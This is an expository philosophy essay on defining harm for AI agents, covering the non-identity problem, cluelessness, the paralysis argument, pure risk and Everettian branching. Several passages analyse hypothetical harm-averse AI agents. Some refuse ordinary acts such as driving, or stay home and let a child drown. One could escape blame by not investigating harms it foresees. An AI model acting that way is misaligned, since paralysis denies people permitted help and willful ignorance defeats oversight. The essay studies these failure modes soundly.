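Molly Gardner proposes a comparison that takes Mia's existence for granted. Roughly, an act harms someone if it causes a condition and they would have been better off in that respect if they had existed without it. Mia would have been healthier if she had existed without the disease, so A harmed her. In Johansson's counterexample, a surgeon gives a blind man normal sight. The surgeon's assistant then tries a procedure that sometimes improves sight further, but by chance it has no effect. If the man had existed without normal sight, he would most likely have had even better sight, so Gardner's account implies that the surgeon harmed him.

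The definition of harm that Beckers and colleagues wrote for machines can lead to the same conclusion about Mia as Gardner's account, depending on which variables the model contains. If the model has a variable for whether Mia exists, we can hold it fixed and switch from A to B. If B's better conditions would then have raised her welfare to 60, policy A harmed her (provided her default is above 40). Without that variable, switching to B means Mia never exists, so there is no better outcome for her to have missed. The calculation also needs an equation for how well Mia would have lived under a policy that would have prevented her birth. This makes sense for a depleted resource, since she would have had more of it, but much less sense for a genetic disorder that was already in the egg she grew from.

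### Changing who is compared

Caspar Hare compares how "the couple's child" fares under each policy, whoever that child turns out to be. The child has 40 under A and 60 under B, so A was worse for "the couple's child". Parfit had already considered this idea and compared it to a general who makes sure his side always wins. The general could do this without any military skill, by changing sides whenever he was about to lose. In the same way, B gives "the couple's child" a better life only by replacing Mia with Leo. Hare's approach also needs a description that fits exactly one person under each policy. If B had led to twins, it would be unclear which of them to compare with Mia.

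Williams, a bioethicist, uses counterpart theory, which treats a claim about what would have happened to someone as a claim about people who resemble them in other possible worlds. Whether Leo is Mia's counterpart depends on which resemblance counts. They differ biologically, but they could be counterparts in another respect because both result from the couple's decision to have a child. Even a gene-by-gene comparison of Mia and Leo would not show which resemblance matters for harm.

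Johansson explores the idea that the victim is a compound of the actual child and the possible one. The compound of Mia and Leo has Mia's brain under A, and so presumably her thoughts and her welfare of 40. Under B it would have had Leo's brain and his welfare of 60, so A made it 20 worse off. This requires Leo to exist in some sense even if nobody ever conceives him. Timothy Williamson defends a view like this, on which Leo exists but is not a concrete thing. There would also be compounds of Mia with each of the couple's other possible children, so the policy would have an enormous number of victims. Johansson doesn't accept the compound view, but he thinks it deserves more attention.

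### Leaving harm out of it

Parfit concluded that the objection to depletion doesn't require it to be bad for anyone. He held that if the same number of people would exist either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. B is therefore better than A because 60 is more than 40, even though the children are different.

This principle doesn't cover choices that affect how many people there will be, and each way of extending it has problems. If we add up everyone's welfare, 100 million people with a welfare of 1 count as better than a million people with a welfare of 80, because the totals are 100 million and 80 million. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. If we use the average instead, a world where everyone is in agony gets better when we add people whose agony is slightly less severe.

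A third approach counts a new life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some critical level, such as 10. A hundred people with a welfare of 5 then count for 100 × (5 − 10) = −500, although their lives are worth living. Four people in torment at −100 count for 4 × (−100 − 10) = −440. So this approach implies that creating the hundred would be worse than creating the four.

Even if philosophers found a principle without these problems, it would not be an account of harm. An agent that followed it would try to bring about the best population, which is a much broader task than avoiding harm.

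### How reach multiplies the problem

Everyday choices can affect who exists, as can policies on the scale of Parfit's. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, point out that anyone who affects traffic slightly changes the timing of many people's days. A difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises an egg. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an act has probably altered a conception if it affects 700,000 days of people's lives in any way, such as one day for each of 700,000 people. One drive to the supermarket may not reach this threshold at first, but a system that controls the traffic lights in a city of a million people would pass it every day. Such a city has very roughly 30 births a day, so within a year the system could affect the identities of thousands of children. Those children will then affect other people's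 timetables, including when some of them conceive.

*The Impure Non-Identity Problem* (Tomlin, 2022) describes how a set of acts can be worse for nobody even though each act in it harms someone. Suppose ten power stations open in a region, and the influx of workers brings together the parents of a girl who would otherwise never have been born. Her parents would still have met if any nine of the ten stations had opened. Pollution from each station lowers her lifetime welfare by one point, and with all ten open it is 50. Each opening harms her, because without it her welfare would have been 51. But the ten openings together do not harm her, because without them she would not exist. An agent that checks each opening for harm will therefore find ten harms, but it will find none if it checks the whole plan.

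Philosophers have mostly discussed these problems for parents, governments and whole communities. In *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, Pummer imagines a carbon policy that is slightly worse for each of the 8 billion people alive now, but from two centuries on leads to trillions of people with much better lives than the different people who would otherwise have existed. *The Ethical Aspects of Choosing a Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2024) similarly argues that drastic limits on mining would change who exists in future generations. Little or no published work seems to consider AI systems in this position, although a widely used system can affect millions of people's schedules every day.

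### When the agent can predict who will exist

Parfit thought that we can usually ignore these effects because we can't predict them. Melinda Roberts, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, uses the same ignorance to defend the view that choices like A can harm. Before the government chose, nobody could tell which child would result. Suppose Mia's chance of existing was one in ten million under either policy, and her welfare would have been 60 if she had been born under B. Her expected welfare was 0.000004 under A and 0.000006 under B, so A was the worse choice for her, given what the government knew.

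An agent with a good enough model could not use this argument. If it knew for certain that Mia would exist under A and Leo under B, Mia's expected welfare would be 40 under A and zero under B, so A would be better for her. Roberts's answer therefore depends on the agent's uncertainty and would reverse as the agent's predictions improved.

But an agent that could predict conceptions might also be able to control them. Roberts points out that it is physically possible for Kavka's couple to refuse the contract and still conceive at exactly the same moment. Similarly, an agent might find a way to carry out B without disturbing the plans of Mia's parents. Compared with that option, A would leave her 20 points worse off. This wouldn't help where the delay itself makes the difference, as in the second medical programme.

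We already know enough to raise the problem, because we can tell that depletion and conservation would lead to different people, even though no existing system comes close to predicting which sperm will fertilise an egg. A perfect model would predict who would exist under each policy and how well each person would live, but its predictions wouldn't determine whether Leo's 60 should count against the government that chose Mia's 40.

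Someone who has never thought about conception will probably say that depleting resources harms future people. If by "harm" they mean making people worse off than they would otherwise have been, they have to withdraw the claim when they learn that who is born depends on when conception happens. By the test used for the physicians who bled their patients, that is a correction. But Parfit was no less concerned about future generations after he saw the problem. An AI system that used the same definition and was instructed only to avoid harm might at first refuse to deplete the resources, then agree once it understood that depletion would change who was born. It would have applied the definition correctly, but the people who wrote the instruction might still object.

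## Can an agent avoid harm if it cannot foresee the long-run effects of its acts?

Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, retells a Passau priest's story that his predecessor, Johann Kühberger, had as a boy saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube. Mogensen uses it to show how an act can have good immediate effects and terrible later ones. If the story is true, millions of people would have been better off had Kühberger not rescued Hitler, so on the counterfactual account the rescue harmed them, even though he could not have known that it would.

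In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that nearly everyone is in Kühberger's position, because small delays change which children people conceive, and those children affect other people for as long as history lasts. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) sets out his argument. The effects anyone can foresee are a tiny fraction of an act's actual effects. So if the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, as consequentialists hold, we can almost never tell whether an act is right. We couldn't even tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. Since he plainly did, Lenman rejects consequentialism. But an agent whose only instruction is to leave nobody worse off has the same difficulty.

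### Effects that cancel and effects that don't

*Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) argues that the remote effects of an act grow, in reply to the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, who compared them to the furthest ripples on a pond, which soon die away. Someone who stops to help an old lady across the road also delays other people, and so changes who will be born.

The good and bad effects are also unlikely to balance. Suppose an act has 10,000 independent later effects, each equally likely to make the world one unit better or one unit worse. Their sum will typically be about 80 units from zero, and this distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. If helping the old lady is worth one unit, the unforeseen effects will nearly always determine whether helping her turned out better than walking past.

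Greaves argues that such effects cancel in expectation. Suppose helping the old lady has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to the birth of a dictator who kills ten million people, which amounts to ten expected deaths. We have no reason to think walking past is any less likely to lead to such a dictator. The expected deaths are then equal on both sides, so the benefit to the old lady decides the matter. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it poses no problem for deciding how to act.

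Greaves's reply assumes that we should give two possibilities equal probability when our evidence doesn't favour either. Lenman rejects this principle, which can give inconsistent answers. Suppose all we know about a book is that its cover has a single colour. If we list the possibilities as "red" and "not red", the chance of red is a half, but if we list ten colours, it is a tenth. Greaves thinks this shows only that the principle needs restricting, since everyone relies on something like it when tossing an unfamiliar coin. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an online reply with the same title as Lenman's article, claims that no such principle is needed, because nobody has offered a reason against saving a child that could compete with the child's life. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails.

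Greaves's example of a complex case is a charity that distributes nets to protect people from malaria. The nets save children's lives, which adds people to the population, but parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. Studies disagree about the overall effect on population size. A larger population might damage the environment or produce more inventions. Foreign funding might also reduce the pressure on governments to provide health care themselves. Unlike the dictator story, these arguments have no exact mirror image. The arguments that the world has too many people rest on different evidence from the arguments that it has too few, and there is no agreed way to weigh them against each other. She points out that decisions about going to war or accepting a job have the same structure.

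### Beliefs without exact probabilities

One response is for the agent to assign a set of probabilities where the evidence doesn't support a single one. Philosophers call such degrees of belief imprecise credences.

Suppose the nets directly do one unit of good, and their long-run effects are either 10 units good or 10 units bad. If p is the probability that the long-run effects are good, the expected value is

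1 + 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 9.

So the nets are better than doing nothing, which is worth 0, only if p is above 0.45. If the evidence allows any p from 0.3 to 0.7, their expected value could be anywhere from −3 to 5.

Under the maximality rule, an agent prefers one act to another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability in the set. So the agent should have no preference between the nets and doing nothing. But the two options aren't equally good. If they were, any small improvement to the nets would make the agent prefer them. An extra half unit of good moves the range to between −2.5 and 5.5, and the agent still has no preference.

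Mogensen applies the rule to a choice between donating to the Against Malaria Foundation and to the Make-A-Wish Foundation. Saving a life for about $4,500 seems far better than granting a child's wish for about $7,500. But the donations could also have slightly different effects on the risk of human extinction, and that difference could outweigh both benefits. Mogensen thinks the evidence about it is too poor to rule out probabilities that favour Make-A-Wish. An impartial donor would then have no reason to prefer the Against Malaria Foundation.

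A fault of the maximality rule is that it can let an agent pass up a guaranteed gain. Suppose Bet A pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't, and Bet B does the opposite. Taking both guarantees $5, yet someone with vague enough beliefs about rain could decline each in turn without breaking the rule. A rival rule tells agents to judge each act by its lowest expected value. This might appeal to designers who want a cautious machine, but in the example it would score the nets at −3 and reject them because of harm that may never happen. Mogensen suspects that the nets are the better choice, but he can't find a decision theory that supports this without understating how uncertain we are.

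### The paralysis argument

Greaves's cancellation assumes that a harm and an equal benefit offset each other. Many people think they don't, and MacAskill and Mogensen argue that these people should do almost nothing at all:

1. Ordinary acts, such as driving to buy milk, change who will exist and what they will do. They therefore cause some deaths and prevent others.
2. We have no reason to expect an ordinary act to prevent more deaths than it causes.
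3. The reason not to harm someone is stronger than the reason to give someone an equal benefit, so the deaths prevented don't make up for the deaths caused.
4. Someone who sits still at home merely allows whatever deaths follow, and it is easier to justify allowing harm than doing it.
5. The unforeseeable effects are so large that no ordinary benefit, such as having milk, outweighs them.

If a drive to the shop eventually changes the identities of a few hundred future motorists, it will probably cause a few fatal accidents and prevent about as many. According to figures that MacAskill and Mogensen cite, the average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and three in every thousand accidents are fatal. So about one motorist in a hundred will be in a fatal accident.

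MacAskill and Mogensen support step 3 with an imaginary pair of dice. Anyone who rolls them gets a dollar, but a low total saves a life and a high total kills someone. People who think harming is worse than failing to benefit will refuse to roll. MacAskill and Mogensen think the conclusion that we should sit still is absurd, and that people who accept both asymmetries have to explain how to avoid it.

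The same problem arises for the harm-penalised utility of Richens and colleagues, if the agent adds up the harm to each person separately. Suppose the default action is to leave the car at home. The drive is worth one unit to the household, and its unforeseeable effects are expected to do 1,000 units of harm to some people and 1,000 units of good to others. The drive then increases expected utility by 1, so an agent with no aversion to harm would drive. But an agent with λ = 1 subtracts 1,000 for the harm, scores the drive at −999 and stays at home.

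### Ways out of paralysis

Lenman thinks we should ordinarily ignore effects that even an ideally conscientious person couldn't foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen object that there is no good way to define "foreseeable". If only effects that are certain count as foreseeable, reckless driving is fine as long as nobody is sure to be hurt. Effects could instead count as foreseeable when their probability is above some fixed threshold. But suppose a woman is about to press a button that will give her a small benefit and has a chance just below the threshold of killing someone. She then learns that it would kill a million people, with the same probability. She should clearly think again, so whether a risk matters also depends on how bad the outcome would be.

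Greaves suggests a better definition in a footnote. An effect is foreseeable if we have clear overall reason to think it more likely after some of the available acts than after others, however unlikely it is. The million deaths are foreseeable because they can happen only if the woman presses the button. A road death in sixty years is not foreseeable, because it is as likely if we stay at home as if we drive. An agent could use this definition to limit what counts as harm, and refuse only acts that make some harm more likely.

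This limit permits rolling the dice if they are as likely to save each person as to kill them, because the roll then makes nobody's death more likely. Anyone who is sure that rolling is wrong has a reason to reject the limit, though they may be imagining a victim who was safe before the roll.

MacAskill and Mogensen criticise a related proposal, that an act is justified if it leaves nobody worse off in expectation. They imagine a town considering an ambulance whose on-board AI will run over a pedestrian whenever that is necessary to save a greater number of patients. Buying it could improve every resident's chances but still seems wrong. The foreseeability limit does better here if we apply it to each of the AI's acts and not only to the purchase, because the AI knows when it is about to hit a pedestrian.

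Another reply is that we don't do harm if it comes about through other people's choices. Warren Quinn suggested exempting harms that other people's wrongdoing causes more directly. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that an arms trader should refuse to sell weapons to a brutal dictator even if a competitor will supply them instead. The example shows that other people's choices don't excuse harm we foresee, but it doesn't show that we are responsible for harm we couldn't foresee. Even if the reply about other people's choices succeeded, it wouldn't apply to many deaths, since a driver who loses concentration, for example, hasn't chosen to hurt anyone.

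We could also count the deaths that an act prevents. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism* explains that people who think harm matters more than benefit can still allow a harm if the benefit is large enough, as when killing one person would save billions. But *Paper summary*, a short account of the paralysis argument, points out that we have no reason to think everyday acts do more good than harm in the long run. Counting benefits works better for acts that aim to improve the distant future, and MacAskill and Mogensen favour this way out. They admit that it would require people to devote almost their whole lives to that aim.

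Step 4 is doubtful for machines. MacAskill and Mogensen accept Bennett's point that people can sometimes kill by keeping still. If a system already controls a city's traffic lights, switching it off would alter as many journeys as leaving it on. It is hard to see why the system would do harm in one case and merely allow it in the other.

### Does better prediction help?

Better evidence can settle some complex cases. If research on population narrowed the range for p from 0.3–0.7 to 0.5–0.6, the expected value of the nets would be between 1 and 3, and the maximality rule would favour them. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) describes complex cluelessness as a matter of credences that new evidence could easily move. But evidence can't always help. Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, argues that someone who has no evidence about a claim and adopts every credence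 from 0 to 1 will sometimes be unable to learn from experience. However much evidence arrives, some credences in the set will have started so close to 0 or 1 that they hardly move.

Prediction can also turn a simple case into a complex one. Suppose a better model shows that helping the old lady will delay a bus carrying a surgeon and a drunk driver. The two possibilities are no longer symmetrical, and the agent now has reasons on both sides that it may not know how to weigh.

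In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow quickly, which limits how far ahead any model can predict. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the atmosphere ten times more precisely extends the forecast by less than a week. MacAskill and Mogensen think chaos is a distraction in this debate, partly because chaotic systems can be orderly on a large scale. A forecaster who can't say whether it will rain on a given day next year can still say that summer will be warmer than winter. So an agent may be able to predict that a policy will cause more floods without knowing whose house will flood.

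### Harms nobody has thought of

Around 1930, chemists introduced CFCs as refrigerants that would not poison people or catch fire. In 1974, researchers worked out that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. An agent in 1930 could have estimated the risks of poisoning and fire perfectly and still have missed the main harm, because its model had no variable for ozone.

Economists and philosophers call this unawareness. In an example from *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024), someone who has never considered the possibility of fraud is too confident that he will make a profit. Merely thinking of fraud would make him less confident.

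DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that ordinary expected value doesn't suit people who want to do the most good for everyone, because they can't conceive of many of the futures that matter. He replaces it with a version that allows for unawareness, and argues that its values are too imprecise to compare any two strategies. In a later summary, also called *Cluelessness*, he argues that we can't assume the unknown consequences cancel, like the two dictators, just because we don't know whether they are good or bad. Discovering one new consequence should change our view of the others. After the discovery about CFCs, for example, people had more reason to worry about other long-lasting chemicals. A commenter replied that we should simply adjust our estimates in the direction the discovery suggests.

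DiGiovanni's argument concerns only impartial concern for everyone, so he doesn't conclude that nothing we do matters. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare*, an entry in a competition for critics of his argument, accepts that our awareness is incomplete but recommends starting with the reasons for and against particular acts. This approach suits an agent told to avoid harm better than one told to improve the world, because the first can at least examine the harms it knows its act would make more likely.

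*Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent who knows that she is unaware of some possibilities. She gives each act a probability ξ of a surprise that her current models can't explain, and gives all such surprises a value v*. The value of an act is then

ξ × v* + (1 − ξ) × (its expected value on her current models).

Suppose an agent assigns surprises a value, v*, of −100. A new refrigerant with an expected value of 10 and a 5% chance of a surprise scores −5 + 9.5 = 4.5. An old one with an expected value of 6 and a 1% chance scores −1 + 5.94 = 4.94, so she keeps the old one. If v* were 0, she would switch. She can revise ξ, the probability of a surprise, as she sees how often surprises occur, but she has to choose v* without knowing what the surprises would be.

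### A limit that moves

CFCs damaged the ozone layer whether or not anyone could foresee it, so people who later judged them harmful were correcting a mistake, as they were with bloodletting. The new knowledge changed which harms an agent could reasonably be expected to avoid. Selling CFCs in 1935 was a reasonable way to protect people from toxic refrigerants, but by 1985 it was a known danger.

If an agent must avoid only foreseeable harms, how far this limit moves as foresight improves depends on whose foresight counts. Lenman's standard is an ideally conscientious human, and courts apply a similar standard to remote harms. Under this standard, a machine would be free to cause harms that it foresaw but people couldn't. If the machine's own model sets the limit, the instruction to avoid harm becomes more demanding as the model improves. The machine could then escape blame by not investigating,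 unless it also had a duty to look for harms.

Greater foresight also brings back the paralysis argument. Suppose an agent about to drive to buy milk can identify a cyclist who will die in thirty years if the car leaves the garage and a child who will drown if it doesn't. The cyclist's death is now foreseeable, so the limit no longer excuses the drive. An agent that gives harm enough extra weight will stay at home and let the child drown, and it will face similar choices with most of its other options. It could look for a route or departure time that saves the child without killing anyone, which an agent with a poorer model couldn't do. If there is none, its choice depends on a penalty for harm that its designers set when nobody could foresee either death.

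## Is imposing a risk itself a harm, and what if every outcome happens?

An agent may know that its acts could hurt somebody without being able to foresee whom. Often nobody is hurt, and the people it put at risk carry on as before. It is unclear whether they have suffered any harm.

*'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'* (Bowen, 2022) describes a woman, Shooter, who goes into her sleeping housemate's room and plays Russian roulette on her. Shooter pulls the trigger once, no bullet fires, and she never plays again. Suppose the housemate never finds out, so she avoids the harms that finding out might cause, such as weeks of lost sleep or having to move out. Philosophers call this a pure risk, meaning one that doesn't lead to the harm it threatened and that the victim knows nothing about.

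On the counterfactual account, Shooter did not harm the sleeper, because the sleeper wakes up just as well off as if Shooter had stayed in her own room. The formula of Richens and colleagues gives the same answer. If living is worth 1 to the sleeper and dying 0, the expected harm was 1/6 when Shooter pulled the trigger, but the harm she actually did was 0. This approach treats risk as a forecast of harm rather than a harm itself.

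Bowen points out that if pure risks are not harms, and the state may restrict people only to prevent harm to others, as Mill thought, then the state seems to have no reason to stop Shooter. The law of negligence has a similar gap. Adar and Perry (2023), in *Negligence Without Harm*, explain that people can't sue someone who carelessly endangered them but did not hurt them, and propose changing this.

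### What the sleeper might have lost

The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argued in 2003 that risk is a harm because people prefer not to be at risk, and frustrating that preference makes them worse off. Bowen replies that people usually want to avoid risk only because they want to avoid injury. If a man wants snow so that he can ski, and it snows but he never goes skiing, the snow does him no good. Similarly, the sleeper wanted not to be at risk because she did not want to be shot, and she wasn't. Some people may dislike risk for its own sake, but what Shooter did matters whether or not the sleeper is one of them. In *Undesirably risky affairs*, Zhou defends the view that unwanted risks can harm people, but admits that it is widely unpopular.

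John Oberdiek argues that risk takes away safe options. If someone sets a trap on a path, a walker can no longer use the path safely, even if she goes another way. Oberdiek counts this as a harm to her autonomy, though not a material one. But the sleeper was not choosing anything when Shooter fired. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, adds the case of someone who shoots at a person in a coma, who has no choices to lose. Putting her at risk seems just as bad.

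Placani's own view is that some risks harm people by violating their dignity. Her argument concentrates on risks that someone imposes intentionally, without consent, and with the aim of causing harm, though she thinks that reckless or negligent risks can also violate dignity. In her example, a daughter is about to shoot her mother from a distance when a car blocks her view. The mother has already suffered a harm, Placani thinks, because her daughter treated her as a target. (Shooter fits this main case only if she hoped to hit her housemate, but she was reckless in any event.)

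Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, replies with a case in which Beth aims a six-shooter at Adam, intending to kill him. She believes she has loaded one bullet, but it is a blank. Beth insults Adam's dignity as much as if the bullet were real, although there is no chance that he will be shot. So even if the insult is a harm, the risk isn't what makes it one. Bowen adds that a tree about to fall on someone puts her at risk without insulting her. On Placani's account, the same risk would be harmful if a person caused it but not if the wind did.

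### Counting the same harm twice

Bowen's most general argument applies no matter why risk is supposed to be harmful. Suppose an electric shock does someone 100 units of harm. One victim has a 50% chance of getting the shock and another has a 25% chance. If risk is a harm in proportion to its size, the first victim suffers 50 units and the second 25, even if neither gets a shock. If both get the shock, the totals are 150 and 125. But most people would say the two victims are equally harmed in that case.

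Finkelstein and Placani answer that when the shock comes, its harm absorbs the harm of the risk, so each victim suffers 100 units in total. Placani compares the risk to a seed and the injury to the plant that grows from it. But then the shock makes the first victim only 50 units worse off, and the second 75. Bowen asks how the same shock could do different amounts of damage depending on how likely it was.

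The alternative is that Shooter wronged the sleeper without harming her. According to Placani, Stephen Perry holds that risk may be a wrong but can't be a harm, because our interest in not being at risk derives from our interest in not being injured. Placani objects that Perry assumes what he needs to prove, namely that risk sets back no basic interest such as dignity. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd thinks that risk is neither a wrong nor a harm in itself. She argues that to risk is always to risk some wrong, so it would be circular to say that the wrong is the risking itself. Placani answers that the wrong of aiming at someone is different from the wrong of killing her.

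Bowen suggests that people have a right to be safe from harm as well as a right not to suffer it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, in which one ball rests at the bottom of a hole and another balances on the tip of a cone. Neither has fallen, but a breath of wind would move the second. Shooter put her housemate in a position like the second ball's, because the gun would have killed the housemate in a situation very similar to the actual one. The right to be safe explains why Shooter's act was wrong without calling it harmful, but applying it requires deciding how similar a situation must be to count.

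An agent told to minimise expected harm would refuse to play roulette on any of these views, because the expected harm is 1/6 before it pulls the trigger. The dispute matters more to an agent whose instructions concern actual harm, or to anyone judging afterwards what the agent owes the sleeper.

### Ordinary risks

If every risk were a harm that an agent had to avoid, the agent could hardly do anything. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, observes that people often impose a risk of serious harm on innocent others for trivial benefits. Driving to buy milk is an example, even if we ignore its effects on future generations.

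A natural solution is to permit small risks, but whether a risk is small enough can depend on whether we assess one act or a series of them. Suppose each car journey has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing a pedestrian, and a rule forbids anything with more than a 1 in a million chance of killing someone. The rule permits each journey. But a man who drives twice a day for fifty years makes about 36,500 journeys, and the chance that he kills somebody on at least one of them is about 1 in 270, so the rule forbids his driving taken as a whole.

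Burri argues that we should rely less on the size of the risk each individual imposes. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has suggested that it is acceptable to expose someone to a risk if this is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Pedestrians benefit from ambulances and deliveries, and most of them also travel by car or bus, whereas the sleeper gains nothing from living with someone who plays roulette. Better statistics would show who bears the risks of traffic and who benefits, but not how equal the shares must be for the system to be fair.

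### Whose probability?

When Shooter pulled the trigger, she thought there was a one-in-six chance of killing her sleeping housemate. Someone who had looked inside the gun would have put the chance at zero. If the housemate was at risk, we need to know which figure correctly measures that risk.

The degree of belief could be Shooter's, since she acted on it. But Rowe argues that a degree of belief exists only in someone's mind and can't by itself make anyone else worse off. Beth believes she has a one-in-six chance of killing Adam with what is actually a blank, but her belief does nothing to him.

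Perry, in *Risk, Harm, Interests, and Rights*, holds that the risk someone imposed depends on what a person in their position ought to have known, which is a moral question. On this view, Shooter can't excuse herself by claiming she thought the gun was a toy. The risk also depends on what people can find out. If every gun had a sensor that showed whether the next chamber was loaded, and Shooter ought to have looked at it, the risk she imposed would be either 0 or 1.

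Another option is to define risk by frequency. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, writes that professional risk analysts usually multiply the probability of an unwanted event by a measure of how bad it is, and treat the probability as an objective frequency or propensity. Suppose someone fires a six-shooter with one bullet at each person in a large group, spinning the cylinder before each shot. About one in six of them would die, but none would die in a group shot at only when the chamber in line with the barrel was empty. The sleeper belongs to both groups, and the frequencies don't determine which group to use. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, argues that regulators have no good moral reason to rely on risk in the frequency sense, and that imposing it should be neither a tort nor a crime if those require harm.

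Rowe thinks objective risk is not a harm either. Suppose a machine picks one of twenty lottery balls and fires a gun at Adam if it picks number 13. Adam seems to have a one-in-twenty chance of dying, but a perfect predictor who knows all the causes at work in the machine can tell that number 13 won't come out. Someone looking after Adam's interests who heard this prediction would pay nothing to switch off the machine, which suggests the risk itself is not bad for Adam.

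Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that Rowe's predictor removes the risk from the example. He understands objective probability as the best judgement anyone could make, given all the relevant facts. If someone could predict the ball with certainty, the probability of number 13 was zero all along, and Adam was never at risk. If no one could, the risk is real, and it can set back Adam's interest in safety without his knowing about it. Stefánsson compares this to the way a day can be too hot for running whether or not the runner has checked a thermometer.

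On this reply, whether a risk exists depends on what can be known. In a deterministic world, where the present fixes everything that follows, a perfect model would assign every future event a probability of 0 or 1. If such perfect prediction counts as possible, Stefánsson's approach would imply that nobody in that world ever suffers a pure risk. If only predictions that people could make with real instruments count, some risks remain, but fewer as the instruments improve. Either way, someone who thought the sleeper had been harmed would have to withdraw that claim on learning that the outcome was predictable, though few people would withdraw the claim that Shooter treated her terribly.

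If the world is fundamentally random, even a complete model could give an outcome a probability of one in six. Such randomness also makes it doubtful whether there is a fact about what would have happened otherwise. But on one interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world is deterministic and a perfect model still contains a figure of one in six.

### The Everett interpretation

Suppose Shooter uses a gun that fires if a certain atom decays within a minute. Quantum mechanics describes the atom as a combination of two states, decayed and not decayed. Each state has a number called its amplitude, and the square of the amplitude's size is the probability of finding the atom in that state. If the amplitudes are about 0.41 and 0.91, the probabilities are 1/6 and 5/6.

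The theory's basic equation, the Schrödinger equation, implies that the combination spreads to whatever the atom affects. After a minute the whole room should be in a combination of two states, one in which the gun has fired and the sleeper is dead and another in which she is still asleep. Nobody has ever seen anything like this. Textbooks therefore add a rule that when someone makes a measurement, all but one of the states disappear, at random and with the probabilities given above.

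In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed dropping this rule. In his interpretation, the Schrödinger equation always holds and both outcomes happen. The two parts of the combination almost immediately stop noticeably affecting each other, because air molecules and light carry away traces of what happened. Each part, or branch, then contains a Shooter who remembers the same evening and sees a single result. A branch's weight is its squared amplitude, and here the weights are 1/6 and 5/6. Physicists disagree about whether Everett was right, and experiments have not settled the question.

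An ordinary revolver might work in the same way. The physicists Andreas Albrecht and Daniel Phillips argued in 2014 that the randomness of everyday events such as coin tosses comes from quantum fluctuations that grow until they affect large objects. The cylinder could therefore stop in different places in different branches. But if Beth's gun contains a blank because of a factory mistake years ago, there may be hardly any branches in which it fires a bullet at Adam, whatever Beth believes.

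Everett's theory is deterministic, so a perfect predictor could work out everything that will happen. But she could not tell Adam whether the lottery machine will pick number 13, because it will pick every number, each in branches with a total weight of 1/20. So if branch weights count as risk, better knowledge would not move his risk to 0 or 1.

### Are weights probabilities?

It isn't obvious that they are. A probability usually measures how likely something is to happen, and in Everett's theory both outcomes are certain. In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch argued that a rational agent should nevertheless make decisions as if weights were probabilities. The philosopher David Wallace developed the argument, most fully in his book *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012). In simplified form it goes like this:

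1. Suppose an atom has two possible results with equal weight. One bet pays $10 on the first result, and another pays $10 on the second. Each bet leads to a branch of weight 1/2 with the money and a branch of weight 1/2 without it. An agent who cares only about the money has no reason to prefer either bet, so she should treat the results like heads and tails.
2. Now suppose the results have weights 2/3 and 1/3, and a bet pays $10 on the first. A further measurement could split the first branch into two branches of weight 1/3 without changing anything the agent cares about. There would then be three branches of equal weight, two of them with the money, so she should value the bet like a two-in-three chance of $10.

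The argument extends to other weights by dividing branches more finely. Its second step assumes that a rational agent doesn't care about splitting in itself. Someone might instead count branches and give each equal importance. The results in the second step would then count equally before the extra measurement and two to one after it. Wallace answers that branches have no definite number. The branch in which the sleeper survives contains countless variations in how the air molecules moved, and the theory doesn't supply a single correct way to divide them.

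Hilary Greaves, whose work on cluelessness came up earlier, argued in 2004 that an Everettian agent needn't be uncertain about anything, because an agent who knows the theory knows she will have successors in every branch. On Greaves's view, a branch's weight measures how much the agent should care about what happens there, which philosophers call a caring measure. The physicist Lev Vaidman has proposed a similar principle.

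Huw Price objects that agents might reasonably care about how welfare is distributed among their successors. Suppose one act gives every successor a welfare of 50, while another gives half of them (by weight) 110 and the other half 0. The weighted averages are 50 and 55, so the second act looks better. But if all the successors exist, preferring it is like giving one child everything and the other nothing. A defender of Deutsch and Wallace can reply that people who dislike gambles also prefer the safe option, and that the welfare numbers should already reflect how bad it is to end up with nothing. However, Price's worry is partly about unfairness between successors, which can't arise in a single world because only one successor exists.

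David Albert, a philosopher of physics, raises a different problem. Physicists believe quantum mechanics because atoms decay about as often as it predicts. An argument about how to bet doesn't explain why we see those frequencies, when people in some branches see quite different ones. Greaves and Wayne Myrvold replied in 2010 that an agent who uses weights in her decisions should also learn from frequencies in the normal way. Anyone unconvinced by that answer will doubt that there is any evidence for the many-worlds theory, and so will doubt the claims about harm that depend on it.

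### A harm in some branches

If Everett was right, "Shooter might have killed her housemate" understates what happened, because she did kill her in a branch with a weight of 1/6. The Shooter who goes back to bed thinking that she did no harm is wrong about the world as a whole.

On the Everettian view, almost any act leads to injury in some branch, and so does almost any alternative to it. An instruction never to cause harm in any branch would therefore forbid nearly everything. A driver who gets home without incident has almost certainly caused harm in some other branch, whereas in a single world he would have followed the instruction not to cause harm, even if he was lucky.

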